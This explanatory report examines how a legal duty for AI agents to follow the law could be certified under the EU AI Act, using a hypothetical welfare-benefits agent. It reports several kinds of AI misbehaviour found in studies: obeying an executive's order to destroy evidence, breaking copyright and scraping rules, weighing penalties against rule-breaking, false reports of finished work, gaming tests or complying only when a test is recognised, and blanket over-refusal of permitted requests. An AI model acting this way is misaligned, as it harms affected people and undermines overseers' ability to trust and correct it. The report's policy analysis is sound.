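# Conformity assessment routes for AI agents required to follow the law

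## Legality mandates and the three ways to certify them

A legality mandate is a legal duty to build or deploy AI agents so that they follow a stated body of law, even when the people instructing them want something else. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. A legislator who creates this duty must also choose a form of conformity assessment, the process of showing, before an agent starts work, that it meets the duty. The law can leave the assessment to the company that developed the agent, assign it to an independent organisation that charges the company a fee, or reserve it for a public authority whose permission the company needs.

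Suppose a public agency uses a "benefits agent" to assess welfare claims, write to claimants and recover overpayments. The company that developed the agent and supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the agency is the deployer. The agent might break the law by misreading a rule and turning down a family that qualifies. It might also carry out a lawful instruction by unlawful means, such as checking a claimant's income in a database it has no authority to search. Or it might comply when a manager tells it to start recovering money before the appeal period has ended.

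### The proposal for law-following AI

The idea in its current form comes from an American law review article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It argued that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to design agents that rigorously satisfy those duties. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The proceedings grew out of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025.

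A law-following agent differs from what *Law-Following AI* (2025) calls an "AI henchman", which is loyal to the person it works for and considers the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. The article's preprint compares the henchman to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. Such an agent would obey the law much of the time, which makes it hard to identify. The proposal centers on constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law. It does not demand perfect obedience to every law, and an agent may sometimes take a legal risk.

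Agents do not reliably follow the law by default. *I must delete the evidence* (April 2026) tested AI models ten times each in a scenario where a chief executive tells them to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 followed the illegal instructions every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, Grok-4 refused in half of the runs, and two Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic consistently refused. Because the test covers only one scenario and several of these models have since been replaced, the scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would break, for example, benefits law. They do show that agents from different developers can react in opposite ways to the same criminal order, so a public agency choosing between two products would want to know how each one responds.

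O'Keefe and colleagues accept that liability has a role, but they doubt that punishing lawbreaking afterwards is enough without checking agents beforehand where the stakes are high. Illegal conduct by a deployed agent may be difficult to detect, and causation difficult to prove. A company may have arranged its affairs so that it cannot pay a judgment. Their main reason is that immunities and indemnities make lawsuits against governments and officials a weak incentive. The workshop *Proceedings* add that human officials may also refuse an illegal order because of fear of prison, concern for reputation or personal morality. An agent trained only to do what its principal intends would lack many of these motives by default. Participants disagreed about how well liability would discipline private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

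O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose developing a technical way to evaluate whether an agent is sufficiently law-following. In some high-stakes settings, every agent would need "some minimal score" on this evaluation before it could be deployed. They are "most enthusiastic" about this for government jobs in which an agent that broke the law could seriously endanger people's lives, their freedom or the rule of law itself.

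They are much less sure what the law should require of private actors before deployment, and describe themselves as "uncertain". They think the state has an obvious interest in ensuring that private agents respect its most fundamental laws, but worry that a badly designed approval regime would intrude on innovation and personal liberty. They suggest that a legislature could instead consider weaker duties, requiring developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably, or to write and assess plans for managing the risk.

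In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter piece for a general audience, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest a way to implement the government half of the proposal. The US Congress would attach a condition to the money that agencies spend on AI agents, requiring the government to prove, by a specified evaluation method, that its agents are law-following before it could deploy them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are firm that this requirement should cover what they consider the most coercive domestic powers: surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. They think work such as designing leaflets for national parks probably needs no such proof.

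The benefits agent falls between these. It does not imprison anyone, but it uses the state's authority to take money from people, many of whom will have little to spare. The most similar example in the article is the tax agent that picks political opponents for audit, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use to illustrate the danger. It seems reasonable to extend their argument to welfare on that basis, though this goes beyond what they argue.

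One of the proposal's two large gaps is the lack of a settled test. The *Proceedings* identify the need for a method of judging whether an agent is sufficiently law-following, and list ways a benchmark can mislead: the test cases may not resemble real ones, they may leak into training data, or developers may game them. Law also varies by jurisdiction, so a good score in one country may mean little in another. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the deeper problem that an agent can comply outwardly without treating the law as binding. AI agents also have a record of finding shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without serving its purpose.

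O'Keefe and colleagues also do not settle who should grant permission to deploy an agent or who should run the evaluation. When they discuss computer chips that would refuse to run uncertified agents, they allow for "some private or governmental certifying body". Their proposal requires proof before deployment but leaves a legislator to choose the institution.

### Who assesses, who pays and who waits

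European law has names and detailed procedures for two of the three routes, self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. In self-assessment, which the EU's AI Act calls "internal control", the provider alone assesses conformity. A notified body is an independent organisation that assesses products for a fee, after a state has designated it and notified the European Commission. Under the third route, government pre-approval, nobody may deploy an agent until a public authority has given permission.

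| | Self-assessment | Notified body | Government pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The provider | An independent organisation with a state designation | A public authority |
| Who pays | The provider, in staff time | The provider, through a fee | The taxpayer, unless the law charges the applicant |
| Who answers for a wrong approval | The provider | The provider; the body may also lose its designation | Depends on the statute; the authority shares at least the political blame |
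| How long deployment waits | Until the provider finishes its own checks | Until the body issues a certificate | Until the authority says yes |

The entries for the first two routes follow the version of the AI Act compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act contains no general system of government pre-approval for AI, so the last column describes a choice a legislator would still have to make.

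The Act does have one narrow rule of this type. Police who want to use live facial recognition, or another form of real-time remote biometric identification, in public spaces need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which may grant it only if it finds the use necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases, police may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop at once and delete the results. The rule requires approval of each use, whereas a legality mandate would more naturally require approval of the agent. Even so, it shows that EU legislators will require official approval before deployment when they consider the intrusion serious enough.

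If somebody wrongly approves the benefits agent, claimants bear the loss first, whichever route the law prescribes. "Who answers" concerns only legal responsibility, which determines whether the loss later moves to someone else.

The opposite error is to hold back an agent that would have followed the law. A provider judging its own product has little reason to make this mistake, but a public authority has more, since people will blame it for a scandal and seldom notice a delay. Delay still harms claimants, who wait longer for decisions if the agency cannot use a tool that works. O'Keefe and colleagues call the loss of state capacity perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal for government agents. They are optimistic that careful design can address this objection but have not yet produced such a design.

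### The European product-law model

The EU developed its procedures for physical goods. *The Blue Guide* (Deli-Vidács, 2024), a presentation from the Commission department responsible for industry, traces their history. Early European product laws were very detailed. From 1985, legislators set only "essential requirements" and left the details to technical standards. A 2008 reform made the rules on assessment, accreditation and market surveillance more coherent, and a new market surveillance regulation followed in 2019. The Blue Guide itself is the Commission's manual for this body of law. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (ICAEW, 2022), a note from a British accountancy body, describes the manual as non-binding but key to interpreting the rules. It lists machinery, toys, medical equipment and drones among the goods the manual mainly covers.

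The AI Act applies the same model to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those put to the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III. The benefits agent is clearly one of these, because the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

1. The legislator writes an essential requirement, which states what the provider must achieve and leaves the technical means open. One requirement in the Act is that people can effectively oversee the system while it operates. For the benefits agent, a caseworker would need to be able to override a refusal or halt the agent.
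2. A European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes a harmonised standard that fills in the technical detail. Standards are voluntary, as the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance explains. A provider who follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, within limits, and a provider who prefers another solution has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.
3. The provider compiles technical documentation, and either the provider or a notified body assesses the system against the requirements. Article 43 of the Act determines which, and for the benefits agent it is the provider.
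4. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance.
5. The provider affixes the CE marking, the familiar two letters on toys and kettles, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. Provider and system also go into an EU database, where a public agency must register its own use as well.
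6. Market surveillance authorities check systems that are already on the market and can order a provider to correct or withdraw them.

In this sequence, public authorities do most of their work at the end. No official has to approve the benefits agent before the agency switches it on. This route relies on the provider's signature and the threat of a later check, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want high-stakes government agents to need permission first.

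For AI, both the standards and the national frameworks for conformity assessment have also been delayed, as EU legislators acknowledged in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. A legislator who borrowed the model today would therefore be adopting a design with a long record in goods but very little in AI.

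### The object of certification

The AI Act defines conformity assessment by reference to one set of requirements, those in Chapter III, Section 2. According to Osborne Clarke's text, these cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of them requires a provider to show that the system will refuse an illegal order, so the assessment does not certify that an agent obeys the law in general.

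These requirements do cover some other law. Providers must look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and must manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. If the system processes personal data, as the benefits agent would on every claim, the declaration of conformity must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. This statement is the closest the Act comes to certifying that a system obeys another statute, but it covers only one field of law and is made by the provider.

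The accuracy requirement covers a little more than it may seem to. The provider of the benefits agent would presumably define its purpose as deciding claims correctly, and an agent that misapplies the eligibility rules is inaccurate by that measure. The provider's tests might well catch the error that led to the family being wrongly turned down. They would be less likely to catch a problem with the manager's order to recover money before the appeal period ends, because an agent could carry out that order accurately and log every step, while a caseworker who was able to stop it never did.

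The Act's procedures are therefore a model for a legality mandate but do not amount to one. A legislator could reuse the documentation, assessors, declaration and later checks largely unchanged, but would need to add an essential requirement that names the laws an agent must follow and describes the conduct that counts as following them, precisely enough for an assessor to test.

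## Writing a duty to follow the law so that it can be assessed

An assessor needs a requirement that an agent can fail. If the requirement is only "The agent shall follow the law", two competent assessors could examine the same agent, reach opposite verdicts and have no agreed way to tell which was right.

European policymakers have left this problem aside before. In June 2018, the Commission set up an independent expert group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published them in April 2019 and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines concentrated on the ethical and robust parts, according to Hughes-Jennett in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They gave no comparable guidance on how to achieve lawfulness, and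 neither does the AI Act.

### How legality differs from a product property

A laboratory tests a kettle's insulation by applying a set voltage for a set time and measuring how much current leaks. The limit is a number, and a second laboratory should get the same result. Assessing whether an AI agent follows the law is more open-ended, for four reasons.

An agent may meet an unlimited range of laws and situations. A kettle has only a few places where current can escape, but the benefits agent faces a new combination of facts with every claim, and even a deadline can depend on those facts. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. That person has 60 days to appeal because the opponent is a federal agency, but would have 30 against a private opponent.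 An agent that answered "30 days" could cite a real rule on the right topic and still be wrong, and an assessor who checked only that the rule exists would pass it.

Many rules also depend on vague standards or on somebody's state of mind. For example, the agency might be allowed to recover an overpayment only if the claimant should reasonably have noticed it. An assessor can't measure reasonableness directly, but could compare the agent's judgments with those of a panel of people. In their report on the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which language models, like human jurors, judged carelessness more by how common a precaution is than by what it costs. Some scholars think the human level is too low a standard. One proposal would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than all the people and AI systems doing the same activity. This would replace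 the vague standard with a rate, but an assessor working before deployment has no injury figures for the new agent.

Duties that depend on a state of mind are even harder to assess. Most workshop participants preferred to attribute to an AI system the intention that best explains its behavior, and many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. A drafter can often avoid the question by prohibiting the conduct itself, such as sending a claimant a false deadline, regardless of intent.

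A change in the law can make an agent break it even if nobody has touched the agent's software. For example, if an agent passes its assessment in November and the legislature raises the income limit for a benefit in January, the agent starts turning down families who qualify. Law also differs by place. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list several places whose law might apply, including where the agent operates, where its servers are and where the affected people live. They add that developers will have to keep updating the tests as the law changes.

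Finally, only courts settle what the law means, so a later judgment can show that an assessor's results were wrong. Laboratory tests differ in this respect, because a laboratory can misread a meter but a judgment can't change how much current leaked. Suppose the agency estimates monthly income by dividing a claimant's yearly income by twelve, and the assessor accepts this. Two years later, a court holds that the statute requires the actual earnings of each month. Many decisions the assessor marked as correct were therefore unlawful from the start.

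### What tests of agents have found

Researchers have still built tests that agents can fail. They choose a few rules, fix the facts so that the right answer is fairly clear, and record what the agent does.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to a European legality mandate. It gave seven models ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in six areas including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. It then checked the commands the models sent to their software tools against a list of unlawful commands, each backed by a citation to legislation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully in 55.3% of cases, and Qwen3 14B did worst, at 38.1%. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's standing instructions made little difference. The models are now old, and in the weakest category only about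 30% of trials produced a usable result, so the study is better evidence that such a test can be built than of how today's agents behave.

The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on picking pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. A lawful picture was always available, and the agent could tell it from a restricted one by reading the file's copyright notice. The table shows how often agents and human participants chose a restricted picture in the website task.

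| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 35.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 64.6% |

With no reminder, the commercial models did about as well as people, but a reminder helped people more. When the user dismissed the law, the commercial models became more careful than by default, while the openly downloadable ones became less careful. Hui and colleagues also read 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the copyright notice.

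Opening the relevant document is not enough either. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether six agents would copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites whose terms or technical instructions prohibit automated copying. Given a plain request to copy the pages, five of the agents almost never refrained, and Grok refrained 11% of the time. Compliance stayed low even where agents looked up the site's rules. It rose above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini when the researchers pasted the rules into the request. The test treats copying as unlawful whenever the website prohibits it, but a court might not agree in every case.

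ScrapeBench also shows how an agent can get a good score for a bad reason. When the user said to ignore the website's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 99.7% of cases where the site prohibited copying, but also in 98.5% of cases where the site did not. The model seems to have reacted to the phrasing without working out what each site allowed.

Pressure at work makes agents less reliable. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models on jobs they could finish only by breaking a workplace rule, such as a rule that holds a claim for fraud review. Making the agents more persistent raised violations in 21 of 24 comparisons. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that telling a purchasing agent about the penalty for a violation can backfire, because the agent may weigh the penalty against the benefit and choose to break the rule. They also found that standard benchmark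 scores did not predict which models would comply.

The problem persists in newer models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) covers 19 current models on 41 office tasks designed to tempt them into misconduct. The best four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed some misconduct in 22 to 24% of the runs they answered. These are not rates of lawbreaking, because the misconduct included false statements about finished work and breaches of company policy.

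The most relevant result for the benefits agent may come from *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which compared eight language models with a program that applies eligibility rules as formal logic. The models' errors were concentrated in rules with long chains of exceptions to exceptions. Such rules are common in benefits law, so a provider that tested its agent mainly on simple claims would overestimate its accuracy.

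### Choices for the drafter

O'Keefe and colleagues offer sample wordings for a legality mandate. One would require developers to take reasonable care that an agent is law-following, and another would make deployers strictly liable if the agent is not. Both leave "law-following" undefined. To define it, a drafter must decide which laws count, how strictly the agent must obey them, whose reading of them prevails and what the assessor measures.

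A duty to follow the law can cover a named list of laws or all law. With a list, a provider can write tests for each provision and an assessor can complete the assessment. This suits self-assessment and notified bodies, and lawmakers have already done something similar with traffic law for automated vehicles. The drawback is that the duty doesn't cover laws the list omits. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that law-following agents will have strong incentives to find gaps that lawmakers would have closed had they known about them. A duty to obey all law has no such gaps, but nobody can test for compliance with it, and O'Keefe and colleagues think it may well be too burdensome. It fits better with liability after the event, or with a public authority that has discretion to withhold permission. A legislature could also use both, certifying agents against a list and keeping the general duty as a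 fallback.

If a duty says that an agent must "never" break the law, testing cannot prove that the agent meets it. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a violation, the highest violation rate *p* compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. In the criminal chief executive test from *I must delete the evidence*, the 16 models complied with the executive in 105 of 160 runs, but four of them refused all ten times. Ten clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26% in that scenario. An assessor needs about 3,000 clean runs to bring that limit down to one in a thousand.

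Perfect obedience may also be undesirable. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it is often hard to predict how a law will apply, and that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Workshop participants feared that automatic compliance would give rarely enforced rules an effect that lawmakers never intended, citing EU data protection law as an example. Models can already be too rigid. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that they declined 75% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

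An agent working for a public agency can break the law by refusing to act, for example by withholding a benefit from a family entitled to it. A drafter who accepts some legal risk therefore needs to set one limit for unlawful acts and another for wrongful refusals. This is politically difficult, because somebody has to say in public how many unlawful decisions are tolerable. A notified body can check whether an agent stays within the limits, but the legislature or a public authority should set them, since a provider gains from lenient ones. An absolute ban makes more sense for a few serious acts, and the case for government pre-approval is strongest for those.

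If the agent relies on its own reading of the law, it can deal with questions nobody has answered yet. But it may also reach conclusions that few lawyers share, and an assessor would have no fixed answer to compare them with. None of the three routes works well with such a standard.

A predicted court ruling gives the assessor a firmer standard, because lawyers can say what a court would probably decide. O'Keefe and colleagues see two difficulties. Many rules that bind governments never reach a court, and the agent must not count on winning by hiding evidence or bribing a judge. This standard needs assessors with legal expertise, whom a specialized notified body or a public authority could hire.

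Official guidance is the easiest standard to check against, and a provider could apply it on its own. But the agency that deploys the benefits agent may also write the guidance. If the agency misreads the statute, an agent that follows the guidance will repeat the mistake in every case and still pass the assessment. The drafter can reduce this risk by giving court rulings priority over guidance and by having a body other than the deployer issue the guidance.

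**What the assessor measures.** Claimants care about results, and China's content tests for AI services also examine what a system produces, but an agent can reach a correct result unlawfully. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that an agent's final answer does not reveal whether it checked its authority or limited its use of personal data. To check those things, an assessor needs the record of each step.

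The alternative is to examine how the provider designed the agent: which laws it considered, how it trained and tested the agent, and who reviewed the results. This matches a duty of reasonable care and suits self-assessment, since the provider already holds the documents. But the documents can be in order even if the agent breaks the law. Assessing both the agent's behaviour and its design costs more, but it seems the only defensible choice for an agent with power over people's income. A notified body or a public authority could repeat a sample of the provider's tests and review its documents.

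### One duty in three drafts

Suppose a legislature starts from "the benefits agent shall follow the law" and wants something an assessor can use. A first draft might name the laws:

> The agent shall comply with the Benefits Act, the Data Protection Act and the Appeals Act when it decides claims, writes to claimants and recovers overpayments.

The assessor now knows which statutes to read. The draft leaves out discrimination law, which matters because an agent may learn to treat one group of claimants with more suspicion than another. It also does not specify whose interpretation of the three acts applies, or whether one mistake in ten thousand claims is a failure.

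A second draft describes conduct:

> The agent shall not start recovery before the appeal period has ended, and shall not search any database outside Schedule 1. It shall refuse an instruction to do either, whoever gives it. Where the law is unclear, it shall follow court rulings first, then the ministry's published guidance. If neither settles the question, it shall refer the case to a caseworker.

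An assessor can test the agent by playing the manager who wants the money early. A single early recovery would be a visible breach. But the draft protects claimants only against the wrongs it lists, so an agent can obey its wording and still defeat its purpose, for example by sending letters so alarming that claimants pay before the appeal period ends. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) treats this as a general weakness of aiming at the letter of the law. Aiming at its spirit requires moral and social judgment, which brings back the disagreement that the drafter was trying to remove.

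The third draft adds a method and numbers, which are only illustrations here:

> Before deployment, and after every relevant change to the agent or to the listed laws, an assessor shall run 3,000 undisclosed cases designed to induce the agent to breach the second draft's prohibitions. The agent fails if it commits a single breach. In a separate set of claims, some with several layers of exceptions, at least 98% of the agent's decisions shall match the answer agreed by two benefits lawyers, and the agent shall wrongly refuse or refer no more than 2% of lawful requests. The provider shall keep a record of every step.

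Two assessors who applied this draft should usually reach the same verdict. Part of the assessment could be automated. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes checking welfare decisions against statutory conditions written as formal rules, such as an income limit combined with proof of residence. Each formal term has to be linked to a specific provision, or the check may stop matching the law. A legislature would probably leave such detail to a technical standard, if standards bodies are allowed to decide matters of this kind.

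An agent that completes 3,000 test cases without a breach could still break the law in one case in a thousand, which would mean 100 unlawful recoveries a year in an agency that pursues 100,000 people. The cases must also differ from each other, because 50 versions of each of 60 situations would not amount to 3,000 independent tests. Lichkovski and colleagues expanded 60 hand-written requests into 600 by rewording them, and their margin of error for GPT-4.1 more than doubled when they allowed for similarities between related cases.

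The third draft also leaves out whatever the two lawyers cannot agree on, including most questions of hardship and reasonableness, and these may be the cases in which a claimant most needs protection. It also cannot rule out that an agent behaves well only because it recognizes a test, a danger that Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Keeping the cases secret helps a little, but it affects the choice of route, because a provider that assesses its own agent would know the cases. Somebody else therefore has to write and hold at least some of them.

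## Finding the procedure the EU AI Act assigns to an AI agent

Article 43 of the AI Act determines whether anyone other than the provider has to examine an agent before deployment. This depends mainly on the use the provider intends for the agent, and in some cases on which technical standards the provider has applied. The agent's degree of autonomy does not directly affect the outcome. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define an agent. An agent is one kind of AI system, and its legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects.

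Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended Article 43 by replacing paragraph 3, on regulated products, and left the other paragraphs unchanged. Legislators signed the regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. The *Article 43* page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act shows the old paragraph 3, under a notice that the text is not up to date.

A provider can find its procedure by answering these questions in order:

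1. Is the agent high-risk? If it isn't, Article 43 does not apply and nobody has to assess the agent.
2. Is it part of a product that Annex I, Section A covers, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, even if the agent also has a use listed in Annex III.
3. Does it fall under point 1 of Annex III, on biometrics? If so, the provider needs a notified body, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's requirements. A provider that has done so may choose self-assessment.
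4. Does it fall under points 2 to 8? These cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider assesses the agent itself, whether or not any standards exist.

### Whether an agent is high-risk

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III depends on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this test in detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but providers and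 national authorities have little other guidance.

On the Commission's reading, a provider can't take an agent out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer or splitting the agent into parts. A benefits agent still has the purpose of deciding claims even if a caseworker must sign every decision. If separate modules read payslips, calculate entitlement and draft refusal letters, the Commission would treat them as a single system, and the draft extends this principle to agentic systems that work through linked actions. An agent also stays on the high-risk list when a contractor uses it to handle claims for the agency, because the contractor acts on the agency's behalf.

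Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has completed, checks for unusual patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. The Commission's examples include a tool that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision, and one that looks for inconsistencies in eligibility checks that officials have finished. The exemption does not cover a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case or one that profiles people, for instance by predicting which claimants are likely to have been overpaid.

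The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in the EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, but nobody has to approve the decision in advance. A provider that wrongly exempts its benefits tool skips the assessment, and the mistake may go unnoticed unless an authority reads the documentation.

### Products and biometric systems

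Annex I applies to few software agents. It covers agents that perform a safety function in a regulated product, or are themselves such a product, if the product requires third-party assessment. An agent that adjusts the dose a medical device delivers could be covered. Since July 2026 the Act has stated that components used only for convenience, user assistance or service efficiency don't count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that helps patients book a repair for the same device would therefore normally not be covered.

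Article 43 also no longer applies to agents in machinery. Legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so it is governed by its own sector's law and exempt from most of the AI Act. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

For the products that remain in Section A, the assessment under product law must also cover the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management system. An AI component counts as high-risk only if its product requires third-party assessment, but according to Recital 20 of the amending regulation, the manufacturer keeps whatever choice of procedure the product law offers. If that law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they have applied harmonised standards in full, they can still do so for a product that contains a high-risk agent. Some earlier commentary expected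 otherwise. Nannini and colleagues, writing three months before the amendment, thought every Annex I system would need third-party assessment by a notified body.

But the new paragraph 3 has a condition that makes the older reading roughly right for now. A manufacturer may use the option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, counts one published standard. It covers quality management, which the Act regulates separately from those requirements. Until the other standards are published, or the Commission adopts common specifications instead, a manufacturer in this position will need a notified body.

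The same shortage affects biometrics. Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, typically from camera images), sorting people into categories by biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied only part of a standard, or for any part of a standard that the EU has published with a restriction. If the requirements applied today, every provider of a biometric system would have to use a notified body. Once a complete set of standards exists, a provider that applies all of it can avoid outside review, so independent scrutiny of face recognition may decline as standards improve. That makes much less sense if the standards leave a lot to judgment than if they are precise enough for a provider to apply honestly without help.

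### Self-assessment under points 2 to 8

For the rest of Annex III, the procedure does not depend on whether the provider has applied standards. Article 43(2) requires the provider to assess its own system by following the steps in Annex VI, with no role for a notified body. The provider of a benefits agent therefore assesses it even if it has applied none of the available standards.

Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to move systems in points 2 to 8 to the notified-body procedure, or to parts of it, without a new act of Parliament and Council. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

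The Commission seems unlikely to use this power soon. The duties for Annex III systems don't start until December 2027, so there is no record of self-assessment under the Act to evaluate. The EU's list of system types that notified bodies can apply to assess covers regulated products and biometrics but not public benefits, so the Commission would presumably have to extend that too. Using the power would also change only who assesses the agent and not the requirements, so a notified body would have no more duty than the provider to find out whether the agent refuses an illegal order.

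Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, or a change to the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count. This distinction is hard to apply to agents, because their behaviour can shift as they accumulate memory or use new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

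A change in the law isn't a modification of the system, so Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment when an amended statute makes an unchanged agent's decisions unlawful. The provider may still have to correct the fault under its other duties, but a mandate for agents to follow the law would need its own provision requiring reassessment when the law changes.

### When the duties begin

The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The postponement to these dates covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Article 43 is in the fifth section and has formally applied since August 2026, but until the requirements apply, there is nothing to assess systems against.

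An agent that is already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A provider could therefore sell the benefits agent to one agency in November 2027 and the identical agent to another in 2029, and neither sale would require a conformity assessment before August 2030.

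It is unclear how often providers will benefit from this rule, because companies update agents frequently and replacing the underlying AI model would probably be a significant change. Still, the rule gives providers an odd incentive to leave an old design alone, even though the agent must be updated as benefits law changes.

### Systems from companies that develop their own models

The July amendment gave the AI Office a larger role under Article 75. The AI Office is the only authority that supervises a provider when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system that runs on it. General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks, and they include the language models inside most current agents. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

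Paragraph 1e makes the AI Office responsible for assessing such systems before release if they are high-risk and Article 43 requires third-party assessment. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which it can dismiss with immediate effect. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. The main practical difference seems to be that the provider no longer picks its own assessor.

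Very few systems will qualify. Under Article 43, third parties assess only certain Annex I products and biometric systems. For companies that build on their own models, Article 75 excludes systems related to Annex I products, which leaves only biometric systems. Some systems that police and border authorities provide themselves are also excluded, as later will be every system whose provider has applied a full set of standards and chosen self-assessment. The exceptions don't apply to systems in very large platforms, but a platform feature would still have to be high-risk and need third-party assessment, which in practice also means biometric systems.

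The group could be larger than it looks, because a voice agent that infers callers' emotions from how they speak would count as emotion recognition, and companies with their own models are well placed to sell one. Paragraph 1e does not cover anything under points 2 to 8, including the benefits agent, because no third-party assessment applies to those systems.

### Four agents

The table shows the result for the benefits agent from two kinds of provider, a biometric identification agent with two kinds of customer, and a general office agent with two kinds of marketing.

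| Agent | Status | Who assesses it before deployment | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent, independent provider | High-risk, point 5 | The provider | National authority |
| Benefits agent, developer of the underlying model | High-risk, point 5 | The provider | AI Office |
| Biometric identification agent, private customer | High-risk, point 1 | A notified body, or the provider once it has applied full standards | National authority, or AI Office if the provider also developed the model |
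| Biometric identification agent, police | High-risk, point 1 | A public authority acting as notified body, with the same exception | Normally the same public authority |
| Office agent, high-risk uses clearly excluded | Not high-risk | Nobody | National authority, or AI Office if the provider also developed the model |
| Office agent, marketed for any task | High-risk, on the Commission's draft reading | The provider, unless its uses include biometrics | National authority, or AI Office if the provider also developed the model |

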